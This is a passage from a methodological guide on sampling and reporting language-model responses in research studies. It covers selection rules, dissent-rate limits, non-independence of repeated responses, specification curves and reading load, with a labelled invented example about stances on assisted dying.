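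The range from 5 to 10 covers only the responses the model happened to give, so it is not a margin of error. It tends to widen as the researcher collects more responses, because each one is another chance for a rare stance to appear. With 30 responses per prompt, most prompts might include at least one of each kind, and the range could run from nearly 0 to 12 even though the estimate had become more precise. The full distribution is therefore more informative than its lowest and highest values.

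### A model disclosure statement

The researchers in this example could describe their selection as follows. All the details are invented.

> We tested whether Model X usually gives a supportive response to 12 English prompts about assisted dying when it knows nothing about the user. On 2 November 2026, before generating any responses, we registered the prompts, the coding scheme and the rule "analyse the second of three responses". We exclude responses to four other prompts that we had tried in a pilot. On 4 November, between 10:00 and 10:40 UTC, we sent each prompt three times through the provider's API, in shuffled order and with a new conversation for each request. "Second" refers to the order in which we sent the three requests for a prompt. We used version X-2026-10-01 with its default settings and no system instructions. We repeated only one request, after a lost connection. Two coders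 who did not know the order of the responses classified all 36. They agreed on 33 and settled the other three by discussion. In total, 23 responses were supportive, 7 were against, 4 were neutral and 2 were refusals. The second response was supportive for 6 of the 12 prompts, the first for 8 and the third for 9. Across every possible choice of one response per prompt, the number of supportive responses ranges from 5 to 10, and it is more than half in 87 percent of choices. Whether we find that the model usually gives a supportive response therefore depends on which responses we analyse. We chose the quotations for their clarity after coding, and beside each one we give the number of responses that took the same stance. The supplement contains all 36 responses with their codes, positions and times.

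A short paper could put the fourth paragraph in the main text and the rest in an appendix. The sentence about quotations is easy to forget, but without it a reader may assume that the registered rule also produced the quotations.

### How many responses are enough?

Suppose all three responses to a prompt are supportive. They might seem to show that the model is firm, but they are weak evidence. Call any response that isn't supportive a dissent, and let *d* be the probability of one. The chance of seeing no dissent in *n* independent responses is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. To find the highest dissent rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *d*:

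*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Responses with no dissent | 95% upper limit on the dissent rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |

After three matching responses, the researcher can't rule out that the model dissents more often than it agrees. For larger samples with no dissents, the highest dissent rate the researcher can't rule out is about 3 divided by the number of responses. To show that the rate is below about 3 percent, the researcher needs roughly 100 responses with no dissents.

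The five unanimous prompts in the example can't be combined into 15 responses with no dissent to lower the limit to 18 percent, because the researcher picked those prompts for having no dissent. A prompt with a dissent rate of 30 percent gives three supportive responses about a third of the time, so some of the five may well be prompts of that kind.

Fewer responses are enough if the researcher only wants the most common stance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared small samples with the majority label from 20 responses to each prompt, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A single response matched the majority 92.5 percent of the time on average, and samples of three did so 95 percent of the time. These figures slightly overstate the match because the small samples came from the same 20 responses. They are also averages over prompts, including many on which a model hardly varies, so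 the match will be worse on a question where the model's stance often changes between responses.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of how often a model fails on a safety prompt settle after about 20 to 50 responses. This fits the standard error, which for an evenly split model is 11 percentage points with 20 responses and 7 with 50. The paper suggests sampling until the estimate is stable enough instead of fixing the number beforehand. This can save money, but the researcher has to register the stopping rule and base it on precision. Stopping as soon as the result looks right would bias the study, just as replacing unexpected responses does.

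When a study uses many prompts, the researcher must also decide whether to spend the budget on more responses or more prompts. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of responses per prompt that makes the average most precise:

*K* = √((*S* / *V*) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a response))

As before, *V* is the variance of the stance rates across prompts and *S* is the average sampling variance. For the twelve invented prompts, *S*/*V* is about 1.3. If writing and checking a new prompt takes four times as much work as generating and coding a response, the best number of responses per prompt is about 2.3, so two or three is sensible. If new prompts took no extra work, one response to each of as many prompts as possible would give the most precise average.

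Repeated sampling is still useful despite that last result, because estimating *S* requires more than one response per prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each. They concluded that, on their benchmark, the main reason to repeat was to learn how much the responses vary, and that two or three runs were enough for a rough estimate. They used a low temperature, 0.3, and most problems were either always solved or never solved, so repetition may be more useful on contested questions.

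### Why repeated responses are not independent prompts

Repeated sampling makes it easy to collect a very large number of responses and to overstate what they show. Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues demonstrated this by reanalysing a study of bias in peer review (*Establishing best practices in large language model research*, *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2024).

The original researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether to accept 30 medical abstracts. They attached each abstract to 30 universities in turn, ten from each of three tiers of prestige, and sent each of the 900 combinations 250 times, which gave 225,000 verdicts. The model accepted 38.4 percent of submissions with a top-tier university, 37.5 percent with a middle-tier one and 36.7 percent with a low-tier one. These small differences were highly significant when the verdicts were treated as independent observations.

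But 250 verdicts on one combination are much more alike than verdicts on 250 different combinations. Gallo and colleagues compare the original analysis to asking one person the same survey question 250 times, with no memory of earlier answers, and then treating the answers as if they came from 250 people. Their alternative was a random-effects model:

log-odds of acceptance = baseline + effect of the tier + effect of the abstract + effect of the university

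The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. The study's aim was to measure the tier effects. The last two terms allow for some abstracts and universities doing better than others for reasons unrelated to tier. The method treats the abstracts and universities as random draws from a wider population and estimates how much they vary. A difference between tiers has to stand out against the ordinary differences between universities and between abstracts.

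| Compared with the middle tier | Treating verdicts as independent | With random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, top tier | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06), *p* < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22), *p* = 0.27 |
| Odds ratio, low tier | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99), *p* = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07), *p* = 0.36 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. The estimates hardly changed, but the intervals became about six times as wide on the logarithmic scale, and both now include 1. The data are too weak to show a bias, but they don't rule one out, since they are still consistent with odds of acceptance up to 22 percent higher for the top tier.

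The intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the responses within a group are on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69. With *n* responses per group and a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent observations per group is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For 250 responses, the formula gives 1.45. It approaches 1/*ρ* as *n* grows, so even a million responses per combination would be worth no more than 1.45 independent ones. More abstracts and more universities would have helped. Different versions of a prompt aren't independent either. In a second example, which used five ways of prompting a model for medical diagnoses, the correlation was 0.73.

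The original researchers replied that a model's randomness might make repeated responses independent. The responses may well be independent given a combination's acceptance rate, but all 250 verdicts share that rate, so they measure it very precisely for one combination and provide almost no information about others.

The right margin of error therefore depends on what the claim covers. For the twelve invented prompts, the estimate is 64 percent in each case:

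| What the calculation assumes | 95% interval for the supportive share |
|---|---|
| 36 unrelated observations | 48% to 80% |
| The claim covers only these 12 prompts | 52% to 76% |
| The claim covers other prompts of the same kind | 39% to 89% |

The first interval is too wide for a claim about these twelve prompts and too narrow for a claim about assisted dying in general. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their programming data, where the corresponding interval was typically about twice the correct width for the fixed set of problems and half the correct width for new ones.

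The responses to these prompts probably lean towards support overall, although intervals of this kind tend to be slightly too narrow in small studies. Neither calculation supports the claim that the model would usually be supportive on similar prompts, and a researcher would need more prompts to make that claim.

### A wider test: specification curves

The swap test varies only which response the researcher keeps. A specification curve varies many choices at once. The researcher lists every defensible combination of choices (a specification), calculates the result for each, sorts the results from lowest to highest and counts how many support the conclusion.

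Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied this method to models that play survey respondents. They varied the model, the persona, the question framing, the style of the system instructions, the temperature and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Their grid had 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters.

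The gap between simulated partisans held up on all three questions, pointing in the same direction in 95, 95 and 83 percent of cases. Its size was less trustworthy. On the questions judged well posed, it was between 1.71 and 2.17 times as large as the gap among real voters. The most important choice also depended on the topic. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16 percent of the variance and the model for 6.5 percent, but on the other two questions the model mattered most. A robustness test that varied only the model would have missed the main source of variation on gun control.

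Other findings fail such a test. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 specifications, the results ranged from a reverse effect to one stronger than people usually show. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check. *Large Language Model Hacking* found a similar problem in text labelling. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt could produce a false positive. The paper recommends registering the set-up and reporting every combination tested.

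In a stance study, the list might include the selection rule, the wording of the prompts, the treatment of refusals and the boundary between "neutral" and "in favour". Most of these need only another calculation on the responses already coded. Of the twelve prompts, 8 count as supportive under the rule "first", 6 under "second", 9 under "third", 8 under "majority", 10 under "any" and 5 under "all".

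The share of specifications that agree depends on which ones the researcher lists, so it is not the probability that the conclusion is true. For example, ten nearly identical prompts can outweigh one that differs in an important way. Rules such as "any" and "majority" also suit different claims. Registering the list in advance and leaving out rules that don't fit the claim prevent the researcher from adding specifications just because they agree.

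### Cost and reading load

The economist John Horton and his colleagues argued that it is hard to see the benefit of preregistering an experiment on a model when it costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the same low cost lets researchers try many versions until one works, without leaving any trace. Rerunning the published version would only reproduce the result that the researcher selected.

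The opposite objection is that the procedure takes too much work. Generating more responses usually takes little effort, but reading them takes a lot. Twelve prompts with ten responses each, at 400 words per response, come to 48,000 words. A researcher can't read that much text as closely as a single response.

Stance coding and close reading need different amounts of material, so a researcher with 120 responses to twelve prompts can code them all and read only a random subset closely. Coding takes a minute or two per response, or a judge model can do it. Drawing one response per prompt at random gives twelve texts that represent the prompts equally. The researcher should record the random seed so that others can confirm that nobody swapped an awkward text for a better one.

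A random subset can easily miss a rare stance, so the researcher should also read and quote dissenting responses and state how often they occur: "Four of the 120 responses opposed assisted dying; we print one of them here and the other three in the appendix." Stating the frequency keeps readers from mistaking these deliberately chosen responses for typical ones.

A person should check every response that a judge model labels as dissenting. Suppose 2 of 100 responses dissent, and the judge correctly identifies both but wrongly labels 5 percent of the other 98 as dissenting. The judge then labels about seven responses as dissenting, and about five of those labels are wrong. Checking seven responses takes little time. The researcher should also check a random sample of the rest for dissents that the judge missed.

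If even this is too much, it is better to sample fewer responses than to leave the discarded ones uncoded. A researcher who codes two responses per prompt can see how often the model disagrees with itself, but one who samples ten and reads only one learns no more than from a single response.

### When a single response is acceptable

A single response is enough when the claim is about that response. A journalist reporting what a chatbot told a particular user, or a court examining an exchange that led to harm, needs the actual text. More samples could show how likely such a response was, but not what the user read. One response also shows that a model can take a stance, and it can illustrate a pattern already established from other responses.

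Sampling one response per prompt can also be the best design when a study averages over hundreds of varied prompts and new prompts are easy to obtain. The researcher should then report only the average, since the result for each prompt rests on a single response, and calculate the margin of error from the differences between prompts. Sampling again from even a small random share of the prompts would show how reliable the individual results are.

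Sometimes only one response survives because the provider has withdrawn the model. The researcher can still analyse it, but the wording should match the evidence. One response can support the claim "On 4 November 2026, Model X gave this response in favour of assisted dying", but not the general claim "Model X favours assisted dying".
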